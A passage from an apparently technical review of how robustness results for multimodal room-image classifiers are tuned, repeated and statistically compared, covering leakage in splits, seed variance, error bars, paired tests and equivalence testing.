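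They replaced the split with one that put each actor in only one set, added a validation set, and tuned both methods. AUG still improved the part of the model that handles video, but its overall lead disappeared. AUG scored 61.1%, against 67.2% for the simple baseline and 60.8% for an audio-only model. The standard deviations are about 3 points, so AUG trailed the baseline by about two standard deviations.

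To check that their own rebuilt versions weren't at fault, they also corrected the official code of two other methods. DGL fell from 77.5% to 67.3% and ARL from 76.6% to 65.9%, which are larger drops than almost any difference between methods on this dataset. They fixed both faults at once, so how much each contributed to the drops is unknown.

Picking validation images at random from the SUN RGB-D training set can easily cause the same leak, because photographs of the same room can end up in both the training and validation sets. The sweep will then favour settings that memorise rooms. Holding out whole buildings avoids this, and might also reduce the large gap between Clinger's validation and test scores on NYU Depth V2.

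### The study's own tuning bias

Rheude and colleagues admit that their procedure may favour the simple baseline. They tuned its whole design over 500 trials, then reused the encoder and network sizes that suited it for the other methods. This also helps the other methods, since they start from a good configuration. But a method that works best with a smaller network or a different kind of encoder output was never tested that way. The 100 extra trials also cover search spaces of very different sizes, since OGM adds one hyperparameter of its own and IMDer adds at least five.

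They checked for the bias on AUG with two extra sweeps. In the first, they restored its original linear output layer and searched all its hyperparameters from scratch, except the encoder type, which they kept from AUG's own paper. In the second, they replaced its optimiser. Neither sweep changed the ranking on CREMA-D.

This makes it unlikely that the inherited settings explain AUG's result, but the check covers only one method on one dataset. They did not repeat it for IMDer, MMP or ShaSpec, so their finding that methods built for missing inputs do no better than masking still depends on sweeps that began from the baseline's settings. A full search for those three on MIMIC Symile, with the same 500 trials as the baseline, would test that finding directly.

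## Repeating runs and reporting error bars

Even after a sweep settles a method's hyperparameters, retraining it with the same settings gives a different accuracy. One fusion method described below averaged 55.6% on noisy images from NYU Depth V2 over ten seeds, but its worst seed scored 51.1%. Researchers who trained it only once could honestly have reported either number. Error bars show only the variation from sources of randomness that the researchers varied between runs.

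### What changes from one run to the next

Besides the training seed, researchers can vary the data split, the masks for the missing inputs, or the hyperparameter sweep. Each kind of repetition measures a different source of variation.

| What changes between runs | What the spread shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same seed) | Randomness in the hardware |
| Training seed | Luck in training one recipe on one set of images |
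| Masks in a random missing-input test | Luck in which test images lose an input |
| Split into training and test rooms | Dependence on those particular rooms |
| The sweep | Luck in the search for hyperparameters |

The first row is correct because graphics processors run operations in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025), which trains image networks on very small datasets, notes that results can vary for this reason even with the seed fixed.

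The masks matter only in a random test. If every test image loses its depth map, there is nothing to vary. If each image loses it with probability $r$, the accuracy of one fixed model has a standard deviation over masks of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)\,c}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test images and $c$ is the share of them that the model gets right with one set of inputs and wrong with the other. With $r = 0.5$, $c = 0.3$ and the 654 test images of NYU Depth V2, that is 1.1 points. A tester can remove this noise without any new training by scoring all images in both conditions and taking the weighted average.

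### How much results vary

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) trained a small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. It also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on the much larger ImageNet dataset, using 50 seeds for each. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, but the best and worst seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points, which computer vision researchers often treat as an improvement.

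The 1.8-point range on CIFAR-10 is about what 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would produce (1.77 points on average). Two runs picked at random would typically differ by about a quarter of a point. The range is more useful for judging how much a search over seeds could gain. Picard argues that researchers who adjust a model by trial and error are running such a search without intending to.

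A seed's advantage may not carry over to new test data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites 2023 work by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on a second (the correlation was 3.1%). Picard, in contrast, took the stable spread across seeds after training had converged as a sign that some seeds are intrinsically better.

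Also in 2021, Xavier Bouthillier and others measured each source of variation separately in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, segmenting photographs, two language tasks, and predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. Resampling the data caused the most variance (the square of the standard deviation). Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter sweeps of up to 200 trials with each of three search methods. On average, the choice of sweep caused as much variance as the initial weights.

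The usual practice of repeating an experiment with only new initial weights therefore leaves out the largest source of variation. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, found the same for models of tabular data such as house prices. They trained five kinds of model on four datasets, with 50 training seeds and then with 50 random splits. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, test scores had a wider range across splits than across seeds.

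A much larger study later confirmed the size of the seed's effect. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, keeping the splits and hyperparameters fixed. Of these experiments, 28 were on image classifiers and the rest on time-series forecasting. The table compares some of their results with Picard's.

| Source | Dataset and network | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest |
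|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard | CIFAR-10, ResNet9 | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 1.82 |
| Picard | ImageNet, ResNet50, pretrained | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Coakley and Gundersen | CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 100 | 91.19 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| Coakley and Gundersen | CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | 100 | 67.94 | 1.41 | 6.58 |
| Coakley and Gundersen | UC Merced, ResNet18 | 100 | 91.30 | 0.93 | 5.24 |
| Coakley and Gundersen | UC Merced, small transformer, pretrained | 100 | 97.56 | 0.58 | 2.86 |

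The UC Merced dataset is the closest of these to a room dataset in size, with 2,100 aerial photographs, 1,470 of them for training. The six networks trained on it from scratch had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.0 points, and the three pretrained ones had 0.45 to 0.64. NYU Depth V2 has only 795 training images, so a spread of about a point between runs is a reasonable guess when no input is missing.

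An error bar from one network can't safely be reused for a similar one, though, because neither network size nor average accuracy reliably predicted the spread between seeds among the image classifiers. The spread did depend on training time. The gap between ResNet20's best and worst seeds was 11.0 points after 10 passes through the data and 1.2 points after 200, so a sweep that cuts its trials short will rank them less reliably. The spread can also depend on the amount of data. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which studies networks that estimate their own uncertainty, found that the spread between seeds peaked at particular training-set sizes, where a single run was usually a poor guide to the average.

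Robustness measures can vary far more across seeds than ordinary accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measured how often software could prove that a small change to the input would not change a model's answer. Over ten seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a range of 83 points. Missing-input accuracy is a different quantity, but a tester shouldn't assume it is as stable as accuracy on complete inputs.

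### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose $N$ runs give accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with mean $\bar{a}$. The standard deviation $s$ describes how far single runs lie from the mean, and the standard error describes how uncertain the mean is:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\bar{a})^2}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true mean. It runs from $\bar{a} - t\,s/\sqrt{N}$ to $\bar{a} + t\,s/\sqrt{N}$. The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

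The invented RGB-only accuracies of 60, 50 and 58 from the discussion of worst-case accuracy have a mean of 56, a standard deviation of 5.3 and a standard error of 3.1, so the confidence interval runs from about 43 to 69. Some software, including NumPy, divides by $N$ instead of $N-1$ by default, which makes the standard deviation 18% smaller with three runs.

The multiplier is so large for three runs because three runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the runs are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. With ten runs, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports results for three versions of one image classifier over three seeds. Their mean accuracies were within 0.14 points of each other, but their standard deviations were 0.38, 0.12 and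 0.37. The second version could be three times as stable as the others, or its three runs could have been close together by chance. The paper's 95% interval for the 0.1-point difference between the first two versions runs from −0.6 to 0.8 points.

Extra runs make the standard error smaller but leave the standard deviation about the same. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* compares 8 runs of a network with 80 runs. The means were 57.3% and 58.0%, and the standard deviation was 3 points in both cases. The standard error fell from about 1.1 points to 0.3.

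For two methods A and B with independent runs, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{N_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{N_B}}$$

When two methods' runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between their means is larger than either method's own standard error. It is about 1.4 times as large if the methods have equal spreads and equal numbers of runs.

An unlabeled "±" could refer to any of these quantities. The table shows the 95% confidence interval that a reported "70.0 ± 1.0" would imply for each one.

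| What the "± 1.0" is | Interval with three runs | Interval with ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 70.0 ± 2.5 | 70.0 ± 0.7 |
| Standard error | 70.0 ± 4.3 | 70.0 ± 2.3 |
| Half of a 95% confidence interval | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 1.0 |

The widest interval is six times the narrowest. A reader who knows neither the label nor the number of runs can't use the error bar. Many papers report no error bars. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) checked all 221 segmentation papers from a major medical imaging conference in 2023. More than half reported no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

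### Error from the test set

Repeating a run with new seeds leaves the test images unchanged. A different sample of rooms would give a different accuracy, even for a single finished model. If a model classifies each image correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its accuracy on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 70%, the binomial standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), is 1.8 points on the 654 test images of NYU Depth V2 and 0.7 points on the 4,659 test images of SUN RGB-D. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* compared this formula with the spread from resampled data on three classification tasks, and the two matched well.

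The formula probably gives too small a standard error for rooms. NYU Depth V2 contains several images of many of its 464 scenes, and a model that misclassifies one view of a kitchen may well misclassify another. The test set has about 210 scenes if it holds a proportional share. If the model got either all or none of the images of each scene right, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, so the true standard error lies between 1.8 and 3.2 points.

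Mean-class accuracy has a different standard error, because small classes count as much as large ones:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}$$

where $p_c$ is the accuracy in class $c$. A class with only 20 test images and an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 11 points. In a ten-class dataset, that class alone adds 1.1 points of uncertainty to the mean.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, separate the two kinds of error. For a trained model $g$,

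$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}\mid g)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_g\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid g]\big)$$

The first term is the noise from a finite test set, and the second is the real variation in quality between trained models. Which one is larger depends on the task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trains language models and tests them on 1,000 questions, the sampling error was ±3.4 points and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

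More seeds reduce only part of the total error, since all the runs share one test set and usually one sweep. If the correlation between runs is $\rho$ and the standard deviation of one run is $\sigma$, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

As $N$ grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. With $\rho = 0.2$, no number of runs gives a more precise estimate than five independent ones. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that, after a single sweep, up to 100 runs that changed only the initial weights were at best as precise as two fully independent repetitions, each with its own sweep. Also changing the data split and every other training seed took no extra compute and matched the precision of 2 to 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. On the computers used, 100 such runs took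 21 hours, and 100 fully independent repetitions took 1,070 hours.

Eve and colleagues recommend many random splits for the same reason. In their experiments on tissue scans and text, using 20 splits improved the benchmark's precision as much as making the test set up to 11 times larger. Under an older approximation, going beyond five splits would add little precision when a fifth of the data is used for testing.

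For datasets of room images, each new split would have to keep all the images of a building together. Scores on new splits aren't comparable with published ones, so anyone who re-splits the data also has to rerun the competing methods. A sensible compromise is to report several seeds on the official split and add re-splits only for methods whose scores are close.

A study can still detect small differences despite both kinds of error. Two methods tested on the same images share much of their sampling error, and a paired comparison removes the shared part.

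### Ten seeds on noisy rooms

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, report more about the variation between runs than most papers on rooms. They test on NYU Depth V2 and SUN RGB-D with ten seeds, and give the mean, the standard deviation and the worst seed. Their method, quality-aware multimodal fusion (QMF), fuses class scores with weights that change from image to image:

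$$f(x) = w_r(x)\,f_r(x_r) + w_d(x)\,f_d(x_d), \qquad w_m(x) = \alpha_m u_m(x) + \beta_m, \quad \alpha_m < 0$$

Here $f_r$ and $f_d$ are the RGB and depth classifiers, and $u_m$ is the estimated uncertainty of modality $m$. Since $\alpha_m$ is negative, the more uncertain classifier gets less weight. The uncertainty comes from the classifier's own scores $f_{m,k}$ for each class $k$:

$$u_m = -T\log\sum_k e^{f_{m,k}/T}$$

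With a temperature $T$ of 1, a classifier that gives two classes the scores (4, 0) has an uncertainty of −4.0, and one that gives (0, 0) has −0.7. The second classifier doesn't distinguish between the classes, so its uncertainty is higher and its weight is lower.

A network can also be confidently wrong about a damaged image. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues record how large each modality's loss has been on each training example, and penalise the model for giving more weight to an example with a higher loss. They prove that weights that fall as the loss rises give an upper bound on the error no higher than that of fixed weights with the same average. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a lower error in any particular test.

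The tests add noise to inputs rather than removing them. Zhang and colleagues corrupt 50% of the modalities with Gaussian noise of increasing strength, or with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The results therefore apply to degraded inputs, and a classifier that copes with a noisy depth map may still fail on a blank one.

The table shows results on NYU Depth V2 with clean images and with the strongest Gaussian noise. Concatenation fuses intermediate features, and alignment also trains those features to resemble each other. MMTM and TMC are earlier methods that adjust the fusion to each image.

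| Method | Clean: mean | Clean: standard deviation | Noisy: mean | Noisy: standard deviation | Noisy: worst of ten | Worst seed, in standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 69.14 | 0.67 | 51.99 | 3.11 | 44.95 | 2.3 |
| Concatenation | 70.30 | 0.80 | 53.20 | 3.50 | 47.71 | 1.6 |
| Alignment | 70.31 | 1.28 | 51.74 | 3.41 | 44.19 | 2.2 |
| MMTM | 71.04 | 0.41 | 52.28 | 3.77 | 46.18 | 1.6 |
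| TMC | 71.06 | 0.76 | 53.36 | 2.76 | 49.23 | 1.5 |
| QMF | 70.09 | 0.97 | 55.60 | 2.09 | 51.07 | 2.2 |

Every method varies more between runs when the images are noisy, and for MMTM the standard deviation is nine times as large. Some of the increase may come from the noise itself, if each seed also drew new noise. Either way, a paper that gives error bars only for complete, clean inputs understates the uncertainty of its robustness results.

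QMF leads TMC by 2.24 points on the noisy images. The standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{(2.09^2 + 2.76^2)/10} = 1.09$, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.6 points. QMF is probably better, but the interval includes zero, so ten seeds aren't enough to be sure. QMF also leads late fusion by 3.6 points, three times the standard error, which is stronger evidence that weighting the modalities by uncertainty helps. On clean images QMF is about a point behind TMC and MMTM. That gap is 2.5 to 2.9 times its standard error, so it is better established than QMF's lead over TMC on noisy images.

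With the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, QMF scores 45.69 ± 2.79 and TMC scores 44.65 ± 2.30 (mean ± standard deviation over ten seeds). The difference is 1.04 points with a standard error of 1.14, and its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 3.4. QMF ranks first by mean score, but ten seeds aren't enough to tell which method is better under this kind of noise.

All methods compared on rooms used the same learning rate and dropout rate. The error bars therefore show only random variation between training runs at that setting, and a separate hyperparameter sweep for each method might change the gaps between methods by more than a point.

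Some figures also differ between the main text and the appendix. The main table gives the RGB-only model 63.30% on clean NYU images and the depth-only model 62.65%, but the appendix reverses these scores. The scores are also swapped on SUN RGB-D, where the gap is almost four points. Depth is ahead in the salt-and-pepper results, as it is in the appendix. Anyone using these scores as unimodal references should rerun the models or ask which order is right.

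A second discrepancy affects whether QMF convincingly beats concatenation on SUN RGB-D with the strongest Gaussian noise. Concatenation has a mean of 45.64% in the main table and 48.01% in the appendix. QMF scores 48.58%, so its lead is either 2.9 or 0.6 points. With the appendix's standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 points, so the larger lead is convincing and the smaller one is inconclusive.

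### Worst-seed accuracy

Worst-seed accuracy is the lowest accuracy over repeated runs in one input condition. It depends on how many runs the researchers did, because each extra run can lower the minimum but never raise it. It still seems a natural figure for someone who will train a model once and must use the result.

The accuracy of the worst seed tends to fall as more seeds are run, so a more careful experiment makes the same method look worse. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean for three runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With QMF's mean of 55.60 and standard deviation of 2.09 on noisy NYU images, the expected worst seed would be 53.8 after three runs, 53.2 after five, 52.4 after ten and 50.4 after 100.

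Zhang and colleagues used ten seeds on the room datasets, three on the Food-101 image-text dataset and five on MVSA, a dataset of social media posts. The last two counts follow earlier papers on those datasets. Worst-seed scores are comparable within a dataset but not across datasets, because the worst of ten runs tends to be lower than the worst of three. A smaller gap between the mean and the worst seed on Food-101 is therefore not evidence of stability. The same problem arises if a researcher runs a new method three times and compares its worst score with a rival's worst score from a paper that used ten seeds. If the two methods are equally good and both have standard deviations of 3 points, the difference in seed counts alone gives the new method an expected lead of 2.1 points.

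The minimum is also noisier than the mean, with a standard error of 0.59 standard deviations for ten normal draws, against 0.32 for the mean. In the NYU results above, the worst seeds lie 1.5 to 2.3 standard deviations below their means, slightly farther on average than the 1.54 expected from ten normal draws. The worst-seed column in that table therefore adds little to the mean and standard deviation.

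It adds more when the distribution has a long lower tail. Coakley and Gundersen found that 12 of their 28 sets of image-classification results were not normal, although 10 of the 12 were only mildly so. The other two, both from ResNet56, were clearly skewed towards low scores. On CIFAR-10, 5 of ResNet56's 100 seeds were low outliers. Time-series forecasting had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs per experiment as image classification. In one case, the range over 100 seeds was almost ten times the standard deviation, compared with about five for a normal distribution.

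A worst-seed score can also reveal reporting errors. The lowest of ten numbers can't be more than 2.85 standard deviations below their mean, whatever their distribution, and for $N$ numbers the limit is $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$. The worst seed for concatenation on noisy SUN RGB-D images is 42.95%, which is 5.3 standard deviations below the appendix's mean of 48.01%, so the two figures can't describe the same ten runs. In *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction*, a language model classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 92.9% accuracy and a worst seed of 19.9%. If 92.9% is the mean over seeds, there must have been at least 12 seeds, even if every other seed scored 100%.

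If two methods have different numbers of runs, a tester can still compare their worst seeds fairly. With ten runs of one method and three of the other, the tester finds the lowest score in each of the 120 possible sets of three from the ten, then averages those lowest scores. Tang and colleagues used the same calculation for the best of $k$ hyperparameter trials, with the highest score in place of the lowest. The calculation requires the score of every run, so it can't be done from a paper that publishes only the mean and the minimum.

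## Deciding whether one method is more robust than another

Suppose two room classifiers are tested without their depth maps, and over five runs the one trained with method A averages 0.8 points higher accuracy than the one trained with method B. Whether A is more robust depends on how much that gap varies from run to run and how large a gap would matter to someone using the classifier.

### Five shared seeds

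The accuracies below are invented and are for RGB only. Methods A and B use the same seeds, and each seed fixes the data order, the validation split and which images lose an input during training.

| Seed | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 56.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 58.4 | 57.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 58.0 | 57.2 | 0.8 |
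| Standard deviation | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A paired comparison uses only the last column, whose five differences have a standard error of 0.34. The multiplier for five runs is 2.78, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 1.73. If the tester ignores the seeds and treats the ten runs as independent, the standard error rises to 0.74 and the interval widens to about −0.91 to 2.51.

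Pairing narrows the interval because the two methods tend to do well and badly on the same seeds. Seed 2 was good for both, for example, and seed 3 was bad for A and below average for B. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

which here is 1.745 + 1.005 − 2 × 1.0925 = 0.565. The covariance term removes about four fifths of the variance that an unpaired comparison would have to allow for.

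Pairing runs by seed doesn't always help. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, compared training settings for a small image network over ten shared seeds. In two comparisons, the two settings' accuracies had correlations of −0.23 and −0.44 across seeds, so pairing widened the interval. For one of these comparisons, a new experiment would need 36 runs with pairing and 28 without. Ten seeds are too few to show that the true correlations are negative, but sharing a seed doesn't guarantee a positive correlation.

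When comparing two methods, the seed number matters less than what the runs share. Two networks of different shapes get unrelated starting weights even with the same seed. Even for similar networks, Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that two programs reading the same stream of random numbers fall out of step as soon as one draws an extra number. For a room classifier, it is safer to generate the splits, masks and data order in advance, use them for both methods, and give each method its own random stream for everything else.

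The comparison is undecided on these five seeds. The paired interval contains zero, so A may have no advantage, but it also contains 1.7 points, which many researchers would call a clear improvement. The methods can't be called equal, because the data don't rule out a large gap.

Counting test images instead of runs gives a much narrower interval, but that interval describes the particular trained models rather than the methods. Five runs on the 654 test images of NYU Depth V2 give 3,270 predictions per method, but only five independent trainings. Treating the predictions as independent replicates is a mistake that Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. Knopov and Shvai simulated intervals that resampled only the test images and kept the trained models fixed. When the variation between runs was large, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between methods only about 53%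 of the time, and adding runs did not help.

### How many runs a gain needs

Before running a comparison, a tester can estimate how many paired runs it needs. The aim is usually an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero if the true gain is $\Delta$. For that, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The standard error is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, so

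$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s_d^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\, s_d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The formula assumes that $s_d$ is known. With few runs, allowing for the uncertainty in $s_d$ adds two or three runs. Without pairing, $s_d^2$ becomes the sum of the two methods' variances, and $n$ is the number of runs of each method. These are the results for the example, where the paired $s_d^2$ is 0.565 and the two variances add up to 2.75.

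| True gain, in points | Paired runs, by the formula | Paired runs, allowing for few runs | Unpaired runs per method, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 9 or 10 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 87 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 52 | 240 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. A tester should calculate that number from the smallest gain that would matter rather than the gain found in a first experiment, which may be high by luck.

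The estimated spread is also uncertain. If five differences have a standard deviation of 0.75, the true value could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.2, so the number of paired runs needed for a 0.8-point gain could be anywhere from 3 to 58. Knopov and Shvai tested the effect of relying on a spread estimated from a pilot of five runs per method. They drew pilots from 1,000 trained copies of one network and used them to size new experiments for an 80% chance of success. About two thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small, and only 60% to 66% of the experiments succeeded. Using the upper end of an 80% confidence bound on the variance raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about 50% more runs. In the room example, the same precaution raises the number of paired runs for a one-point gain from 7 to 13.

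Recent estimates from other fields are mostly larger, because their results vary more:

- Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, compared agents with and without memory that learned to find an object in a small grid world. Detecting a gap in success rate took 3 paired seeds for 20 points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points.
- Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book on language models, assumes a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds and no pairing. It takes about 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.
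- *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares each seed's worst case, which is closer to a robustness score. If the rival methods' worst cases were 1.5 times as large, its test would detect this with a probability of 33% at 5 seeds, 69% at 10 and 84% at 15. The paper's own five-seed test found no significant difference, and its fifteen-seed test did against every baseline.

The first two use the same formula as the room example and differ only in the spread and in whether the runs are paired. If each of two room classifiers had a standard deviation of one point and pairing didn't help, detecting a one-point gain would take about 16 runs per method. With three runs per method, you could reliably detect only gains of about three points or more.

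A tester can also reduce the spread between seeds instead of adding runs. Verma reports a training setup with about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7.

### What it takes to call two methods equivalent

Two methods are practically equivalent if they differ by less than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. A one-point margin means a user wouldn't switch methods for a gain of less than a point. The margin should depend on how the classifier will be used, not on how small a difference the experiment can detect. For example, it could be the accuracy a company would give up for a faster model.

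The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the methods differ by at least the margin $\delta$, and it looks for evidence against that. With $\bar{d}$ as the mean difference and SE as its standard error, the two statistics are

$$T_- = \frac{\bar{d}+\delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\bar{d}-\delta}{\text{SE}}$$

A large $T_-$ is evidence that A is not worse than B by $\delta$ or more, and a very negative $T_+$ is evidence that A is not better than B by $\delta$ or more. The methods are declared equivalent only if both tests are significant at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because each test uses 5% at one end.

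With a margin of one point, $T_-$ is 5.4 and $T_+$ is −0.6 in the room example. The first test is significant (p = 0.003) and the second is not (p = 0.29). The 90% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.52, which extends past the margin. The data rule out that B is a point or more better than A, but not that A is a point or more better than B.

Krishnamachari recommends checking the 95% interval instead, which makes equivalence harder to establish. Either rule can be reasonable, but researchers have to choose one before seeing the results.

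The Bayesian version, which Benavoli and others adopted for comparing classifiers in 2017, gives the probability that the true difference lies inside the margin. If every value of the difference is equally plausible beforehand, the probabilities in the example are 71% that the methods are within a point of each other, 29% that A is better by more than a point, and 0.3% that B is. Researchers commonly require 95% in one of the three regions, so this result is also "undecided".

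With that starting assumption, the two approaches nearly always lead to the same conclusion. The Bayesian result is easier to read because it gives a probability for each of the three outcomes, but those probabilities depend on the starting assumption. Rheude and colleagues reported these probabilities for a new dataset in their comparison of fusion methods, whereas the probabilities here are for the average over new training runs.

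Showing equivalence can take far more runs than showing a difference. Knopov and Shvai derive the number of unpaired runs per method for an 80% chance of success when the methods are truly equal:

$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2\,(1.645+1.28)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between runs of one method. For paired runs, $s_d^2$ replaces $2\tau^2$. In the room example, that gives about 7 pairs, allowing for the small number of runs, if A and B are truly equal. If the true difference is 0.8 points, however, showing that it is below one point would take about 88 pairs, because only 0.2 points separate it from the margin.

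Knopov and Shvai started from a published comparison of two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The mean AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.702 and 0.708. To establish equivalence within a margin of 0.01, the 90% interval for the difference had to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, but it ran from −0.032 to 0.043, nearly four times as wide as that range. In a simulation with the same spread, two runs per method would have established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical. An 80% chance would take about 12 runs per method if they were identical, and about 42 if the true difference was the one observed. The estimate of 12 is rough because the spread was measured on four runs.

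They also tested the approach on accuracies. With ten shared seeds, they found two optimisers equivalent within one accuracy point, and did the same for two activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps inside a network). When they repeated the test on every possible set of five of those seeds, they reached the same conclusion for only 7% of the sets for the optimisers and 9% for the activation functions. Most researchers with five seeds would therefore have been unable to decide, although the methods were probably equivalent.

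Other tasks needed many more runs. On a language task with 277 test examples, the standard deviation between runs was 6 points, and a one-point margin would have required 636 runs per method. On another task, two learning rates for a language model, compared over 25 seeds, differed by 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. This interval excludes zero but lies entirely below one point, so one method can be both "significantly better" than another and "practically equivalent" to it.

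### Why three seeds cannot give a significant result

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a cautious rule for labs that can afford only a few runs. The researcher trains both methods with the same seeds, records the differences and applies two checks:

1. A bootstrap interval. The computer draws new sets of differences from the observed ones, with replacement, and calculates the mean of each set. The middle 95% of those means, after a correction for skew, is the interval, and it must lie above zero.
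2. A sign-flip test. If the methods are equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The test flips the signs in many ways and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. That share, the p-value, must be below 0.05.

Du trained image and text classifiers with three seeds and made small changes meant to raise accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points. Under the rule, none of the six comparisons showed a significant gain. In one text comparison, the gain was 1.03 points, with a bootstrap interval of 0.76 to 1.20. An unpaired t-test gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24.

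The sign-flip test could not have given a significant result with only three differences, because they have just eight possible patterns of signs. Even if all three differences are positive, two of the eight patterns (all positive and all negative) are as extreme as the data, so the p-value is at least 2/8 = 0.25. Du's p-values of 0.24 come from drawing patterns at random instead of listing all eight. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues, 2026) reports a result with the same limit, for a method that skips some training computation. The method reduced backward passes by 53.6 points compared with full training, with an interval of 52.9 to 54.3, but the sign test still gave p = 0.25.

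With five seeds, the lowest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, so the test can't get below 0.05 even if it lists every sign pattern. Du expects the rule to detect moderate effects from five seeds, but it needs at least six, which lower the minimum to 2/64 ≈ 0.03. In the room example, 4 of the 32 patterns are at least as extreme as the data, so p = 4/32 = 0.125.

To check for false alarms, Du also compared two identical models. With the same seed, they gave the same accuracy, so every difference was zero. This check confirms that the code works but can't measure how often noise would count as a gain under the rule.

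Du relies on the bootstrap because it makes few assumptions about the data, but Knopov and Shvai found that it gives intervals that are too narrow with very few runs. In their simulations with two runs per method and a large spread between runs, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference only 73% to 84% of the time in the settings closest to real data. They recommend the ordinary t interval for two or three runs. Krishnamachari gives similar advice for fewer than eight runs.

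In the room example, listing all 3,125 ways of drawing five differences gives a simple bootstrap interval from 0.20 to 1.38, which excludes zero. The t interval, −0.13 to 1.73, includes it. A researcher who used only the bootstrap would claim a win for A, but under Du's rule the sign-flip test prevents that claim.

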